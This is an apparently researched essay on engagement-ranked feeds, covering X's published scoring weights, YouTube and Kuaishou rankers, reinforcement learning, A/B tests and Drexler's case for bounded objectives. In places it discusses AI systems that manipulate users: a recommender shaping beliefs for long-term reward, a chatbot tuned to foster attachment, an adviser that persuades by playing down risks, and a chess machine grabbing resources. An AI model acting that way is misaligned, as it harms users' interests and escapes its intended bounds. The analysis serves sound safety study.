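# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems: a narrow objective under strong optimization

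## How a feed ranked by engagement works

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a user from a very large stock and puts them in order. Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* gives the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix, Twitter and Instagram as central examples. Search engines and shopping sites do a related job, but their users begin by typing what they want. A feed usually has no such request, so its designers rely on records of what people clicked, how long they watched, and what they liked, shared or commented on. These recorded reactions are called engagement. Most large feeds put the items that a statistical model predicts will get the most engagement at the top.

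Early designers of recommender systems asked people for their opinions. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for the discussion forum Usenet, let readers rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's rating of a new post from the ratings of similar readers. Netflix began with star ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, reports that few people would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. A site can record these on every visit without asking for an opinion.

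### One request, from stock to screen

Suppose someone opens X, formerly Twitter, and the app requests a new "For You" feed. X (2026) has published much of the code behind this feed, which makes it a convenient example. The software first loads the person's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. There are far too many posts to examine closely, so the software then narrows them to a manageable pool, a step engineers call candidate generation or retrieval.

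Retrieval has to use little computation. X takes part of the pool from recent posts by followed accounts and finds the rest by similarity search. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for every post. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score, which is high when the post looks like a good match for that user, and the highest-scoring posts go through. In *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer who traced the code counted a few thousand posts entering the pool. At YouTube in 2016, this stage narrowed millions of videos to hundreds, according to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of a paper by Google engineers. X then filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain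 muted words.

The remaining posts go to a larger, slower model, which is practical to run because the pool is now small. For each post, the model estimates separate probabilities that the user will like it, reply to it, open the author's profile, mute the author, report the post, and so on. X's May 2026 documentation lists fifteen such reactions, while the developer counted about sixty predictions in the code that X released in August. The model compares each post with the user's history, independently of the other posts in the pool, so X can store the scores for three minutes and reuse them if the user refreshes the feed.

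A formula combines the predictions into one score per post, and the software sorts the posts by score. Companies often then adjust the order for diversity, fairness or revenue. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial recommendation, lists this as a separate stage called re-ranking. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, while posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of theirs. X's software selects 50 posts, runs a final check for spam, violence and deleted material, and displays 35.

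After the feed appears on the screen, the app logs what the user does with each item, even if the user ignores it, and each record can become a training example for the next version of the model. The log is biased because it covers only items that the current system showed. It also mixes an item's appeal with the effect of its position on the screen. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), which describes YouTube's ranker, notes that a person may click a video because it was listed first. Zhao, Hong and colleagues added a small side network to estimate the effect of position and keep it out of the main network's estimate of interest.

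### The weighted score

In its common form the score of item *i* for user *u* is a sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k \, P(\text{reaction}_k \mid u,i)$$

Each P is the model's estimate that this user will react in way *k* on seeing this item, and each *w* is a weight. The probabilities come out of training. The weights come from the company, which in choosing them decides how much a reply should count against a like. Twitter was the first major platform to publish such a formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

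X's August 2026 release included the weights then in use, though outsiders cannot check that X's servers run exactly the published code. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it (these probabilities are invented). The like and the reply would each add 0.05 to the post's score, and the report would subtract 0.0234, leaving about 0.077. If the chance of a report were 0.1%, the report would subtract 0.234 and the score would fall below zero.

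A rare reaction needs a large weight to affect a post's score much. The developer explains that the formula applies each weight to a prediction of how likely one viewer is to react that way, rather than to a count of reactions. When the weights came out, many readers divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

The weights also change. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows each release, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps over the following months, and the weight on a like is now 0.708. The number that engineers train or tune a system to raise is called its objective, and on a working platform they revise the objective regularly.

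YouTube's engineers combined their predictions by weighted multiplication instead of addition. They set the weights by hand, aiming for good results on both engagement and what they called satisfaction, meaning behavior such as likes and ratings. With multiplication, one very low prediction can greatly reduce the score of an item that does well on everything else, whereas in a sum a high prediction can make up for a low one.

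### Clicks or minutes

The same videos, shown to the same audience, can rank differently depending on the objective. For example, video A might have a 10% chance of a click and an average watch time of 2 minutes per click, while video B has a 4% chance of a click and an average of 12 minutes. A ranker that sorts by the probability of a click puts A first. One that sorts by expected watch time puts B first, because A's expected watch time is 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 minutes and B's is 0.04 × 12 = 0.48 minutes.

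*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a ranker that optimizes for watch time. The paper's stated reason for not ranking by click rate is that doing so "often promotes deceptive videos that the user does not complete", or clickbait. YouTube has also given its own account of the move away from clicks.

YouTube's method of predicting watch time modifies logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, which are the number of showings that led to a click divided by the number that did not. YouTube's version weights each clicked showing by the minutes the user then watched and gives each unclicked showing a weight of one. If video A is shown 1,000 times and gets 100 clicks and 200 minutes of viewing, 900 showings had no click, so the weighted odds are 200/900, or about 0.22. If video B is shown as often and gets 40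 clicks and 480 minutes, its weighted odds are 480/960, or 0.5. The true expected watch times are slightly lower, at 0.2 and 0.48 minutes per showing, because the odds leave the clicked showings out of the denominator. This error is small as long as clicks are rare, so a model built to classify clicks can estimate minutes watched.

### Three ways to train the ranker

Most of the above describes supervised prediction. Engineers treat each displayed item in the log as an example and the user's actual reaction as the right answer, then adjust the model until its estimates fit. For yes-or-no reactions such as a like, Zhao and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss. If *p* is the predicted probability of the reaction, the loss is −log *p* when the reaction happened and −log(1 − *p*) when it did not. The average loss is lowest when the predictions match the real frequencies. For quantities such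 as time spent, they use the squared error. This training favors accurate predictions, whether the model predicts that everybody will click an item or that nobody will. The software maximizes predicted engagement afterwards, when it sorts the items by score.

Supervised prediction has little data to work with for items that few users have seen. A video that the system has never shown has no clicks, so a ranker that relies on past clicks may never show it. Bandit learning addresses this by showing some of these items to see how users respond. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In one common method, the software keeps a range of plausible like rates for each item, draws one value at random from each range, and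 shows the item with the highest draw. An untested item has a wide range, so it sometimes has the highest draw. Each response narrows the range. X's code contains a routine of this type for picking which little-seen post to move up to around fifteenth place in the feed, though it was off by default in the August release.

A bandit treats each recommendation as a separate round, as if what the user sees now had no bearing on what the user does next. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the usual formulation, a Markov decision process. The system is at each moment in a state, for instance a table of the user's recent clicks by topic and by hour. It takes an action, which is to recommend an item or a bundle of items. A reward follows, such as a click, and the state changes with some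 probability that depends on the action. The learning method looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the current recommendation, *r*₁ is the reward for the next one, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get.

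If video A from the earlier example is the short opening episode of a series, each recommendation after it brings 0.5 minutes on average, because the feed can recommend the next episodes. Each recommendation after B brings 0.3 minutes. With a discount factor γ of 0, only the first recommendation counts, and B scores higher, 0.48 against 0.2. With γ at 0.9, the later recommendations are together worth nine times as much as one of them, so A scores 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7 and B scores 0.48 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.18. A scores higher whenever γ is above about 0.58.

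A recommender system is myopic if training increases only the immediate reaction to each recommendation, and long-horizon if training increases total engagement over many future recommendations. Supervised ranking by clicks or minutes is myopic, and so is an ordinary bandit. Reinforcement learning with a discount factor well above zero is long-horizon. The boundary is somewhat blurry, since engineers can train a supervised model to predict whether the user will come back next week and add that prediction to the score. In the research that Kasirzadeh and Evans review, reinforcement learning produced significantly more engagement than supervised learning or bandits, which gives companies a reason to try it.

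### The A/B test

Whatever the training method, a company needs to know whether a new ranker does better than the old one on live traffic. Past logs are a poor guide because they record how people responded to the old ranker's choices. The standard method is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old ranker or the new one and compares the two groups' averages after some days or weeks. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so a gap too large for chance to explain must come from the ranker.

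With enough users, the method can detect very small effects. Suppose daily viewing time has a standard deviation of 60 minutes across users and each group has a million members. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then 60 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 0.085 minutes (5 seconds). A change that adds 12 seconds to average daily viewing would be distinguishable from noise, though no user would notice it.

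YouTube's ranking objective was also "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results", according to a passage from the 2016 paper quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017). A test can measure effects that the ranker's training leaves out. YouTube director Beaupré describes the company's aim as long-term value to the user, which it judges partly by whether people return, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. A company that keeps whichever ranker brings more people back after a month is selecting for a long-run result even if every ranker it tests is myopic. But the tests miss some effects because both groups use the same platform. If a new ranker leads video makers to change what they produce, the old ranker's group sees the changed videos too, so the comparison misses that part of the effect.

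### Why AI safety researchers took an interest

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm their makers did not intend, saw feeds as a working example of a problem they had mostly discussed in theory. Vendrov and Nixon argue that the big platforms use thousands of engineers and a great deal of computing power to raise numbers that are easy to measure but only weakly related to what users care about. They also expected feeds to offer practical lessons for more capable AI, since feeds have to learn from limited human feedback and withstand constant attempts at manipulation, and their wide use quickly shows whether a remedy works. Their essay originally listed addiction and political radicalization among the results, but in 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence tying such harms directly to recommender systems was weak. Kasirzadeh and Evans take up a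 narrower worry, raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a system trained by reinforcement learning might choose items for their long-term influence on the user's interests and beliefs, as well as for how well they suit the user's current interests.

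## What is narrow about maximizing watch time, and what is not

A recommender system can be narrow in at least five senses: its objective is a single number, it does only one kind of task, it has only a few kinds of action open to it, it knows little about the world, or its effects on the world are small. A system can be narrow in any one of these senses without the others. A feed is narrow in most of them, but its effects are broad.

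### A feed on each count

Total watch time is a single number, and so is the score that X computes for each post, though it combines about sixty predictions. But such an objective doesn't specify how a system should raise the number. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the example of a system with full internet access whose objective is the net flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet on a price falling, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make it fall.

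A feed also does one kind of task, picking and ordering items, but those items can be about anything, including news, medical advice, politics and jokes.

X's ranking software can take only one kind of action, which is to fill the places in the feed from a pool of candidate posts. It cannot write to a user or edit a post. Within that limit it has a great many options, since a pool of 2,000 posts allows about 10¹¹⁵ different ordered feeds of 35, although the software scores posts one at a time and never compares whole feeds.

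The ranker also has limited information, though more than it used to. In its description of the ranker, reprinted by HackerNoon, X says it "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and left the model to work from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. The model can't detect a quarrel at home or a bad night's sleep unless it changes what the person clicks. In May 2026, X added components for understanding the content of posts. According to Mick, X now also uses Grok, a language model, to label posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click.

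A feed is limited in its task, actions and knowledge, but not in its effects. Those limits do not keep the effects small, because the effects come from what people do after they see the feed. Billions of people use feeds, and the order of the items influences what they see and how long they stay. Video makers and publishers depend on that order for their audience. Researchers disagree about how large and how harmful these effects are.

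### Drexler's case for strong optimization

Drexler argues that strong optimization can make a system safer, contrary to a common worry in AI safety that the harder a process searches for a high score, the more dangerous the resulting system becomes. His reason is that optimization strips out whatever the task does not need. A competitive race car, for example, cannot carry a load of passengers. Likewise, an efficient translation program cannot plan a route for a vehicle, since that ability would take up memory and computing time without improving any translation.

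The argument holds only if the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, so that results far away, much later or outside the task don't count toward it. The objective must also penalize resource use and unintended effects that people would care about. Drexler thinks essentially all practical tasks are, or could be, bounded in scope and duration.

Drexler gives no formula, but the reasoning is easier to check with one. Suppose developers compare candidate systems *s* by the value

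$$V(s) = B(s) - \lambda R(s) - \mu E(s)$$

where *B* is the benefit on the task, *R* is the resources used, *E* is the size of the unintended effects, and λ and μ are the prices that the developers put on *R* and *E*. If μ is zero and the effects do not change *B*, they are off-task effects, meaning consequences that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes. A system that causes them ties with an otherwise equal system that does not, and harder optimization does nothing to break the tie. If μ is above zero, the harmless system wins, and harder optimization pushes *E* down.

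The term λ sets the penalty for computing time. Planning takes computing time, so a high λ favors systems that cannot plan beyond their task. Drexler notes that developers can set λ to shape the system and need not match it to the real cost of computing.

The protection can fail when an unintended effect raises *B*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ranker gets 60 minutes of viewing a day from the average user, while another gets 62 by keeping people up ten minutes later. With no penalty for lost sleep, the second ranker wins by 2 minutes. If each minute of lost sleep subtracts 0.3 minutes from a ranker's score, the second ranker falls to 59 and the first one wins. With a penalty of 0.1, the second ranker still wins, 61 to 60. Lost sleep is no longer an off-task effect here, because it adds to the number that the developers want to raise, so the total penalty has to be larger than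 the viewing time it adds.

### A translator and a chess engine

Translation suggests that a system can be safe without being ignorant. Google trained its 2016 translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a later design had 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Drexler points out that a translator could draw on psychology, history and chemistry and still do nothing except turn one text into another. Its goal extends no further than the sentence it is translating. More optimization improves the translation or produces the same one with less computing.

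The translator meets Drexler's conditions because of how its developers measure success, and they could measure it differently. If a company chose whichever version of its translator kept people in the app longest, it might end up with one that made every news story a little more lurid than the original. The software would still map text to text, but its objective would now depend on the reader's behavior.

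Drexler recounts a conversation around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that a narrow goal can be served by a subgoal of enormous scope. In Minsky's example, a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could convert all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery, even though the game itself takes place on 64 squares. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on an AI safety forum, describes a better-known version in which an AI that has to prove a famous conjecture in number theory turns the whole solar system into computing hardware.

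Real chess engines can't buy more hardware, however much it would help. An engine gets a position, a time limit and a fixed computer, and it returns a legal move. Minsky's machine, by contrast, has no limit on resources and can act outside the game. A time limit on the goal alone might not be enough to stop it, since a little more computing nearly always makes a win slightly more likely. Drexler proposes limiting the resources as well as the task, so that pursuing a grand subgoal uses more resources than it yields.

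A feed's ranker is like the ordinary engine in this respect, because it cannot buy servers or sign up new users. The company that runs it can do both, and both raise total watch time. This matches Drexler's expectation that grand subgoals such as acquiring resources would get in the way of a bounded AI service, but that the organizations using such services would naturally pursue them.

### Does watch time have a stopping point?

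Whether a feed meets the time condition depends on which part you consider. A single request takes moments. A myopic ranker's objective ends with the immediate reaction to each item, much as the translator's ends with the sentence. A long-horizon system also optimizes for later rewards, but the discount factor sets a soft limit on how far ahead they count. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 recommendations later, or about three of X's feeds, counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

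Maximizing total watch time has no point of completion, unlike translating a document or winning a chess game. The only ceiling is the 1,440 minutes in each user's day. The objective also has no geographic limit, since it adds up minutes from every user everywhere, and little limit in scope, since anything that makes a person watch longer raises the total.

A company can build a feed entirely out of bounded parts and still pursue an unbounded goal with it, as it does whenever it uses A/B tests to pick the myopic ranker with the highest total watch time. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) raises a similar doubt about Drexler's broader picture of a future in which many specialized services take the place of one general AI. Ngo accepts that developers can train many services to be bounded and myopic, but thinks this is much less clear for a system that directs the others.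 Such a system might well get an open-ended goal like maximizing shareholder value, and Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. On today's platforms, managers and engineers direct the systems and can decide when to stop.

Designers could also cap the watch time that the objective counts, for example at 30 minutes per user per day. A ranker that kept people watching for three hours would then score no higher than one whose users stopped after 30 minutes. Leaving watch time uncapped is a choice about what to count, and the task of recommending doesn't require it.

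### What the score charges for

Drexler's other conditions concern the resources a system uses. Feeds do economize on one resource, computing, which is why X starts with a search that takes little computation and reuses recent scores. This has the effect Drexler describes, because a ranker that must score thousands of posts in a moment has little computing time for anything else.

The user's time is also a resource. A watch-time objective adds the time a person spends, whereas the developer of a translation system who counted waiting time would subtract it, because people want translations quickly. X's formula counts many other reactions, but it also adds time. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, under the August weights each second that the model expects a person to spend on a post adds 0.004 to the post's score. An expected minute adds 0.24, almost half of the 0.5 that a like would add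 if the model were certain of it.

The formula does penalize posts for some effects on the user. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists four predicted reactions that count against a post: "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. With the August weight of −43.2 on "not interested", a 0.56% chance of that reaction cancels the credit for a minute of viewing, if the model's raw predictions go into the formula unchanged. When a post's penalties outweigh its credits, the software compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive total.

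But all four penalties depend on the user pressing a button. They penalize annoyance, which people notice at once and can report with a tap. A video that keeps someone awake until two in the morning is not penalized unless the model predicts that the person will object to it, and a viewer who is enjoying the video has no reason to object. The same is true of a gradual change in someone's opinions or habits. X's published formula has no term for lost sleep or for these gradual changes, so Drexler's condition holds only for effects that users complain about.

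X has recently begun to rely on more than users' complaints. Mick found that when Grok labels a post as fishing for replies, the published code looks up that label while building the feed, and X says that "predicted replies are not counted" for such a post. Mick could not confirm that the last switch in the process is on. X has also written, but not turned on, a 70% cut for posts by strangers that draw unusually many reposts or link clicks for their number of likes, a pattern it calls "negativity". Both rules reduce the credit for suspect kinds of engagement, but neither measures how a post affected its readers.

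### A chatbot built to keep people talking

Drexler anticipated problems with services of this sort. In a short passage on "seductive and addictive" applications, he notes that AI already helps make games more addictive, build comfortable filter bubbles and tune messages for appeal without regard to truth. People welcome such services despite the harm to themselves, and Drexler thinks the question of what to do about that may be intractable.

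Elsewhere in the report, Drexler's example of a system that absorbs human attention is XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft released in China in May 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe building it as a companion for long-term emotional connections with people. They measured success by the average number of conversation turns per session, which reached 23. By then, XiaoIce had exchanged messages with more than 660 million users. They modeled a chat as a Markov decision process, the same framework that researchers use for long-horizon recommender systems. The chatbot's action is a reply or a choice among its skills, and the reward comes from the user's responses.

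The designers knew that a bot could raise such a number with tricks. A reply like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but few people return to a bot that always answers that way. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged over one to six months of conversations, so that losing users would lower the score. They also kept skills such as booking tickets, which shorten a chat by getting things done, because they expected a useful companion to strengthen its bond with users in the long run.

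The longer horizon removed a crude way of raising the number, but it also gave the designers more reason to encourage attachment. The paper by Zhou and colleagues follows one user who started by trying out the chatbot's functions. After seven weeks he was talking to it almost every day, and two weeks later it was his preferred choice whenever he needed someone to talk to. The paper presents this as a success, and it may have been one. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that users credited their conversations with a more positive outlook, emotional support and a sense of belonging. Without a comparison group, that feedback cannot show whether they were better off than similar people who never used XiaoIce.

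XiaoIce can compose its own replies, which gives it far more kinds of action than a feed. Its objective is much like a feed's, since neither the number of conversation turns nor the number of minutes watched has a point at which the job is done.

### Advice and its acceptance

Drexler also warns about AI systems that give advice, and this warning fits recommendations closely. Suppose a client follows a piece of advice *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and following it brings a result worth *v*(*a*), while ignoring it brings nothing. An adviser optimized for results will maximize *p*(*a*) × *v*(*a*), and one way to do that is to persuade the client. If the adviser presents a plan worth 10 honestly and half of all clients follow it, the plan scores 5. If the adviser plays down the risks of a plan worth 8 and 90% follow it, that plan scores 7.2, so the adviser would choose it.

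Drexler's remedy is to judge advice by the result it would have if the client followed it. The probability that the client follows it then no longer affects the score, so the honest plan wins 10 to 8 and the adviser gains nothing from persuasion.

Expected watch time is the chance of a click multiplied by the minutes that follow, so it has the same form as the adviser's score. Leaving out the chance of a click would mean comparing videos A and B from the earlier example on minutes alone, 2 against 12, and a misleading title would no longer raise a video's score. The ranker would still favor whatever keeps people from leaving, because every further minute is another decision to keep watching. Following ordinary advice is different from benefiting from it, and a watch-time objective counts only the following. To use Drexler's remedy, a platform would need a separate measure of what the viewing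 was worth to the viewer.

Drexler doubts that the market would supply the remedy by itself. If developers compete and their success depends on demand for their systems' output, the most popular systems may be those tuned to seduce users, just as the news stories that draw the most attention are often false. A platform that stopped counting watch time after thirty minutes, or added a penalty for lost sleep to its objective, would face this problem because its users could spend the rest of the evening on a rival's feed.

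## How strong the optimization is

A platform that competes with rivals for users' time in the evening has good reason to increase its watch time. How much it does so depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects among its options for a high value of the objective.

Optimization pressure is the amount of selection a process does among options, which is different from its capability, its computing or its success. A leading language model can write software and prove theorems, but it applies little pressure if its job is to pick the better of two videos, because it has only two options. The amount of computing can change greatly with little effect on the results. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a redesign at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with 400 million daily users, that cut the computation needed by a billion-parameter recommendation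 model to about a sixteenth with almost no change in accuracy. Success can also occur without pressure, since viewing goes up during a snowstorm even though no process has selected anything.

### Selection in bits

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes by how well they meet the objective, then count how many are at least as good as the one the process achieved:

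$$\text{bits}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

Each bit of selection halves the number of items left to choose from. Picking the single best item from a billion takes about 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. If a feed first uses a quick, rough search to narrow the billion to 1,000 candidates, that search accounts for about 20 of those bits, and choosing one of the 1,000 accounts for the other 10.

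The answer depends on what counts as an outcome. If each possible feed of 35 posts counts as one, the 10¹¹⁵ feeds mentioned earlier would allow about 380 bits, although X's software never compares whole feeds. The answer also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, compares the result with a default distribution of outcomes. Finding a watchable video counts as many bits if the default is a random upload, and very few if the default is a list of last week's hits. Comments under Yudkowsky's essay objected that the count ignores difficulty, because a search that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another.

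For feeds, the biggest gap in the measure is that the software selects on a prediction. Thirty bits of selection by a poor predictor achieve little. To see how little, suppose that the time a user would spend on each item follows a bell curve, and that the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the real times. Under the simplest assumptions, the item with the highest prediction out of *n* will on average beat the mean by

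$$\rho \times m_n$$

standard deviations, where *m*ₙ is the average height of the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve. For a billion items, *m*ₙ is about 6. A perfect predictor gets all 6 standard deviations. One with a correlation of 0.5 gets 3, which is what a perfect predictor would get from a stock of only 500 items. One with a correlation of 0.1 gets 0.6, barely more than a perfect predictor would get by taking the better of two random items. In that last case, 30 bits of selection on the prediction do about as much as one bit of selection on the real thing.

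Kuaishou's OneRec system, which handled about a quarter of requests in the company's apps by mid-2025, generates a batch of candidate videos for each request and selects from them. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), generating 512 candidates instead of 8, which is six more bits of selection, raised a predicted preference score from 0.08 to 0.34. Doubling the batch to 1,024 raised it only to 0.39, and the engineers settled on 512 to save computing. The scores came from another model, so they don't measure how much more people watched.

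### Ranking and training

The software that orders a feed is literally an optimizer, because it sorts items by a score and keeps the top ones. Kuaishou's has to answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each in less than half a second. Engineers, rather than this software, determine the score by writing the formula or training the model that produces it.

Training also selects, but among settings of the model's parameters rather than among videos. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of examples. Kuaishou trained OneRec on about 18 billion examples a day, using 720 high-end graphics chips. Supervised training optimizes the parameters for accurate prediction, not engagement.

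OneRec replaces the separate retrieval and ranking steps with one model, which generates a short code for a video much as a language model generates the next word. In the first phase of training, the model learns to reproduce what the company's older recommender showed people. Its developers point out that this alone cannot make it better than the older recommender, so a second phase uses reinforcement learning to raise the probability of videos that earn a high reward. Pressure toward engagement then acts directly on the model's parameters. The learning algorithm still does the searching, but engineers define what it searches for when they write the reward.

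Larger models predict more accurately, but the gains shrink as the models grow. When Kuaishou's engineers increased the size of the second version, OneRec-V2, from 0.1 billion to 8 billion parameters, its prediction error fell from 3.57 to 3.19. The curve they fitted to these results levels off at 3.13, so a much larger model trained on the same data would improve little further. The engineers deployed a version with 1 billion parameters.

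### Testing and the choice of targets

A/B testing is an outer loop, a slower process that selects among whole learning systems by their results. Each choice supplies few bits of selection, at most one for choosing between an old ranker and a new one and three for picking the best of eight versions. But a test compares what large numbers of real people did, so a model's errors in predicting their behavior cannot distort the comparison.

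The gains companies report from single tests are small. OneRec increased the time people spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.54% and in its Lite app by 1.24%. In a later one-week test on 5% of traffic, OneRec-V2 added another 0.467% and 0.741%, respectively. For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, 0.54% is about 19 seconds. If all 400 million users spent an hour a day, a 0.5% increase would still add two million hours of viewing a day.

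Twenty improvements of 0.5% would compound to about 10% if they lasted and didn't overlap. The results in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* suggest that overlap is common. Engineers tested two rewards for the new model, one based on a model's predictions and one based on how long people actually watched. Used separately, the rewards raised time in the main app by 0.269% and 0.299%, but together they raised it by 0.283%. Some of the differences are probably noise, because two tests of what the report describes as the same setup gave 0.227% and 0.299%.

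A company could use a fixed rule to adopt whichever version of its recommender scored higher, and the optimization would then run without anyone's judgment. Kuaishou's engineers look at more than one number. When they let OneRec-V2 handle every request for 1% of users, time spent in the company's two apps rose by 0.4% and nearly 1%, and comments in the main app rose by 29%. But views of "cold-start" videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in the Lite app. A rule based only on time spent would have approved that version, but the engineers called the drop in cold-start views a critical challenge.

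The company also decides what to measure. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) why so many firms settle on engagement. Companies want advertising revenue and loyal users, but neither helps decide which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. Engagement gives the software feedback on every post. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of something harder to measure.

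These choices shape what the rest of the system optimizes. In 2018, Facebook began scoring posts by "meaningful social interactions", a sum of predicted likes, comments and other reactions with weights that staff set by hand. A further multiplier favored people close to the user, even if that meant somewhat less short-term engagement. At Kuaishou, the prediction-based reward raised comments in the main app by 15.5%, while the reward based on viewing raised them by 0.9%. Both used essentially the same learning method and model, so most of the difference came from the target.

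The search is mostly automatic, but people set its targets. The company is therefore the optimizer when it comes to responsibility, because it can change the targets or stop the search. It still may not control the results. Kuaishou has hundreds of goals, some of which conflict, and Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. Video makers add further selection when they copy whatever the ranking favors.

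### Which feeds learn for the long run?

A long-horizon system can give up some engagement now for more later. Real feeds may or may not do this, even when they use reinforcement learning.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel et al., 2018) describes a live YouTube system that picks candidates from millions of videos. REINFORCE is a standard learning method that makes a choice more likely when high rewards follow it. In YouTube's version, the reward for recommending a video includes clicks or watch time from that video and, with less weight, from later in the user's session history.

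The system had to learn mostly from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, so Chen and colleagues reweighted the records to correct for this. If the old recommenders would show a video 1% of the time in some situation and the new one would show it 4% of the time, that record counts four times. For a whole sequence of recommendations, the exact correction multiplies these ratios across all the steps. With twenty steps and a ratio of 2 at each, one record would count about a million times and outweigh the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore used only the ratio for the current recommendation and accepted a small bias.

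This shortcut limits how far the system can plan. It estimates later rewards as if the old recommenders would keep making the later choices, so it doesn't directly search for a series of recommendations that work together. Regular retraining partly makes up for this, because each new version learns from logs that earlier versions helped produce.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the YouTube system counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, which is much longer than a single click but far too short to capture a change of taste over months. The live tests changed watch time by less than 1%. In one test, watch time rose by 0.07% when the system made some random choices for 5% of traffic to learn from the responses. The tests covered only one component, and YouTube's other recommenders and its final ranker stayed in place.

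*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) presents a software platform for reinforcement learning and reports that models trained with it replaced supervised systems at Facebook. Its examples are sending notifications and streaming video. Facebook similarly described using it for notifications, video quality and the suggestions of its assistant M. Neither account lists ranking the news feed, but notifications bring people back to the app, so a system that chooses when to send them affects engagement over a longer period. In a live test, the notification model at first performed as well as the old system, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on the results of its own choices.

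Kuaishou's OneRec-V2 uses reinforcement learning but still optimizes for short-term behavior. Its reward is based on how long a person plays each video compared with how long that person usually plays videos of similar length, so watching 14 seconds of a 15-second clip can count for more than watching 40 seconds of a ten-minute video. Videos in the top quarter on this measure get +1, videos the user marks as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0. Kuaishou's engineers chose playing time partly because it correlates with time in the app and with users returning over a week. They acknowledge that the model does not yet optimize long-term value directly, and they plan to move in that direction. In the one-week live test, the measure of seven-day retention rose by only 0.069% in the main app and 0.034% in the Lite app.

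Other recent work supports this. *RecoMind* (2025) describes immediate feedback as the usual training target for web-scale recommenders. Its method trains a recommender in a simulator to raise engagement over a whole session. On a video streaming platform, this increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. This figure isn't comparable with Kuaishou's much smaller one, which measures time rather than the number of videos. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) presents a method for optimizing the retrieval step over whole sessions. Its review of earlier work says that OneRec-Think, which builds recommendation into a language model, uses reinforcement learning mainly to predict the next interaction.

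*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports live tests in which Pinterest rewarded its recommender for engagement that comes later. The tests ran on 1.5% of home feed traffic for three to four weeks and produced statistically significant gains. The company tracks the number of "successful sessions", which is correlated with how many people use Pinterest in a given week. The correlation alone doesn't show that successful sessions bring people back, since people who like Pinterest would have more successful sessions and also return more often.

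Published accounts describe long-horizon learning in parts of some feeds, usually over hours or a single session. X's published formula scores a post by the reactions to that post. Companies can run systems they have not described, and their A/B tests can favor long-run engagement even where the training optimizes only for immediate responses.

### What personalization adds at Netflix

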